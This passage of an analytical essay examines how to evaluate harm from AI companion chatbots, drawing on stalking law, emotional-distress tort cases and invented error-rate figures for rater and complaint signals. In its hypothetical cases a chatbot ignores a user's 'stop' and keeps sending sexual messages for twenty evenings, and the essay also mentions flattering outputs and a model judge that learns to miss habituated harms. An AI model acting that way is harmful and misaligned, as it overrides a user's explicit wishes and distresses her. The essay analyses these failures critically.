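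A New Zealand parliamentary committee recommended something similar for stalking. Under its version of the *Crimes Legislation (Stalking and Harassment) Amendment Bill* (2024), a person commits the offence by repeatedly targeting someone while knowing that this is likely to cause fear or distress, whether or not the victim is afraid. The judge can treat the behaviour as a reason for a heavier sentence if it persisted over a long period and caused distress or was likely to.

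The bill would also let the police send the person a written notice, after which the law would presume that the person knew the likely effect of continuing. A chatbot policy can treat the word "stop" as the same kind of notice. A company whose system has received it can hardly claim not to know that further sexual messages are unwelcome.

### The American tort of inflicting distress

The United States has a civil claim with similar elements, called intentional infliction of emotional distress. Under the usual definition, the defendant must have intentionally or recklessly caused severe emotional distress through extreme and outrageous conduct. Courts judge outrageousness by a very high objective standard, which insults and ordinary rudeness do not meet. The plaintiff must also have actually suffered severe distress.

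*Harris v. Jones*, a 1977 Maryland case, failed much as *Iyer* did. A supervisor at a General Motors plant had mocked a worker's stutter more than 30 times in five months. A jury awarded damages, but the state's highest court ruled against the worker because he had not shown that his distress was severe. He had been seeing a doctor about his nerves for years before the mockery began, and there was little evidence of how much the mockery had worsened his condition.

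In American courts, conduct that would merely annoy most people can count as outrageous if the defendant knows that the victim is unusually susceptible to it. In *Nickerson v. Hodges* (1920), pranksters in Louisiana knew that a woman with a history of mental illness believed that her dead relatives had buried gold in the area. They buried a pot of earth and stones for her to find and let her open it in front of a crowd at a bank. She never got over the humiliation, and the court awarded damages to her heirs.

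The defendants were liable because they aimed the joke at someone they knew would not laugh, even though an ordinary person might have. The victim's weakness helps make the conduct wrongful if the defendant knew about it, which is not the case under the eggshell-skull rule.

A chatbot company rarely intends to distress anyone. But if it has received complaints for months that "stop" doesn't work and hasn't fixed the fault, a plaintiff could argue that it was reckless. The argument would be stronger if the user had told the chatbot that she was recovering from a sexual assault.

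### How many cases each form finds

The choice of test is a question of principle, but it also determines how many harmful conversations an evaluator finds. In an invented example, a company has 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful by the objective test. Its raters catch 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 2% of the rest. Users complain about 15% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the rest.

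Suppose also that the two signals are independent, so that raters are equally likely to catch a harmful conversation whether or not the user complained about it. Requiring both signals then finds 80% of 15% of the 1,000 harmful conversations, which is 120. Accepting either signal finds 800 plus 150, minus the 120 counted twice, which is 830. The same steps give the number of false alarms among the 99,000 harmless conversations.

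| | Harmful conversations found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters alone | 800 | 1,980 | 29% |
| Complaints alone | 150 | 495 | 23% |
| Both required | 120 | About 10 | 92% |
| Either sufficient | 830 | About 2,465 | 25% |

Requiring both findings gives a short list of flagged conversations that is nearly all correct but misses 880 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Accepting either finding misses only 170, but three out of four flags are mistakes.

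Now suppose users get used to the messages and complain about only 7.5% of the harmful conversations. Requiring both signals finds 60 cases instead of 120, while accepting either still finds 815. If a chart counted only cases with both signals, harm would appear to have halved even though the chatbot had not changed.

In these figures, complaints are evidence of a harm that exists whether or not anyone complains. If a law makes the user's distress part of the definition of harm, as section 22 does, a conversation that didn't distress the user is not a missed case. If a user was distressed in his first weeks but became habituated and never complained, those early conversations are still missed cases.

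In practice, the two signals are rarely independent. The most blatant abuse is easy for raters to spot and also the most likely to make users complain. If the raters caught every harmful conversation that drew a complaint, requiring both signals would find 150 and accepting either would find 800. The opposite can happen when the harm depends on something only the user knows. For example, raters may see nothing wrong with a nickname that belonged to the user's dead sister. If all 150 complaints concerned harmful conversations that the raters had missed, requiring both signals would find none and accepting either would find 950.

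Shared mistakes about harmless conversations can damage the short list even more. If users and raters made mistakes independently, only about 10 of the 495 mistaken complaints would coincide with a mistake by the raters. If a fifth of them did, perhaps because both users and raters misread an app's dark humour, there would be 99 false alarms instead of 10, and the share of correct flags would fall from 92% to 55%.

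Habituation can affect both signals too. If the raters also used companion apps and were as accustomed to the messages as everyone else, they might catch 40% of the harmful conversations instead of 80%. Accepting either signal would then find only 445 of those conversations. A company creates the same problem if it trains its model judge on users' complaints, because the judge will learn not to flag whatever users have stopped reporting.

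A company can estimate the overlap by having a careful panel review a random sample. The sample has to be large because, at these rates, 10,000 conversations would include about 100 harmful ones, and only about 15 of those would have drawn a complaint.

### Matching the form to the decision

Different mistakes matter for different decisions, so one organisation may reasonably use several forms.

| Decision | Suitable form | Use of the user's reaction |
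|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model before release | Fixed rules, plus the objective test | None exists yet |
| Training | Either signal to find cases, then a careful review | Helps to find cases |
| Moderation | Objective threshold, or the user's own request on matters of taste | Sets the priority |
| Compensation | Both required | Shows the injury and its size |
| Punishment | Fixed rule or objective threshold, plus fault | Affects the penalty |

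Before release, a developer is deciding about a type of behaviour rather than individual conversations, so it does not need to find every instance. A few dozen confirmed cases of the chatbot ignoring "stop" are enough to show that the command is broken.

Training on everything that either signal flags would be a mistake, because most of those 3,295 conversations are harmless and the model would learn to avoid them. Suppose a second panel reads all of them in full, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and clears 95% of the harmless ones. That leaves 747 harmful conversations and about 123 false alarms. The resulting list would be 86% correct and contain six times as many harmful conversations as a list that required both signals. The result would be worse if the second panel tended to repeat the first one's mistakes. Neither signal helps much with flattery that pleases users and looks harmless to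 raters, so training also needs tests designed to find it.

Moderation here means intervening in one user's conversations, for example by switching off a feature. Mistakes are usually easy to reverse, so likely harm is enough to justify acting, as it is for New Zealand's take-down orders. On matters of taste, such as a man's request that the chatbot not mention his hair, the company can do what the user asks without finding any harm.

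Compensation is different because it is for an injury. It should be paid only when the conduct was harmful and the person was hurt or left worse off. The injury can be physical, financial or emotional, so a user who is happy with the dangerous medical advice they followed can still qualify.

For punishment, the worst mistake is to punish someone who did nothing wrong. Requiring both findings may help prevent this, but a court can instead demand strong proof of what the defendant did and knew, so that guilt doesn't depend on how tough the victim was. The case of the man who threatened to burn down a house illustrates the problem with making guilt depend on that. Requiring actual distress is still sensible for an offence as broad as section 22, because otherwise a prosecutor could charge almost anyone who had been cruel online. It adds little protection for the innocent when the rule is narrow,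 such as one against continuing to send sexual messages after being told to stop.

### Verdicts on the four users

For the companion app, the third form works best: an objective threshold, with the user's reaction as the measure of gravity.

The messages to the distressed user were seriously harmful. Sexual messages on twenty evenings after she had typed "stop" would distress a reasonable person who relied on the app for company, and they left her frightened and unable to sleep. The company should fix the "stop" command at once. She also has the best case for compensation, though she would need evidence that the messages caused her sleeplessness. The company's best reply is that she could have deleted the app on the first evening, so a reasonable adult would never have become seriously distressed. That reply would be persuasive if she had installed the app the day before, but it is much weaker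 when deleting the app means losing a companion.

The unbothered user received harmful messages too, but they did not harm her in any way that calls for payment. The company should still count the messages as failures and fix the cause, because the next person to receive them may be badly upset. One can object that this describes a harm without a victim and overrules a woman who knows her own mind. That is a good reason not to list her as a harmed user, so the company should count harmful outputs and harmed users separately. The messages were still unacceptable, because she had asked for them to stop and the app ignored her.

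The messages to the habituated user were harmful throughout. The evaluator should judge how serious the early ones were by how he felt when they arrived, and he could have a claim for any injury he suffered in those weeks. The later ones are less serious on present evidence, though his calm does not excuse them. But people's tastes do change, and an evaluator who always trusts the first reaction can't take that into account. The company can address this by repairing "stop" and asking him what he wants now, using the questions about consent already described. If he then chooses to have the messages, any sent after that are not harmful, but the ones he had tried to prevent still are.

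The compliment to the unusually sensitive user was not harmful. A reasonable person would not mind being told that a new haircut sounded nice, and nothing suggests the chatbot had reason to expect that this user would. This is the hardest verdict to defend, because his hurt may have been as real as the distressed user's. One reason for judging by a reasonable person is that a speaker cannot adapt to everybody, but a chatbot talks to one user at a time and can easily adapt to him. That is a good argument for adapting once he has said something, but he had told the chatbot nothing it could adapt to before the first compliment. If he had already described years of bullying about his hair, even that compliment might have been careless.
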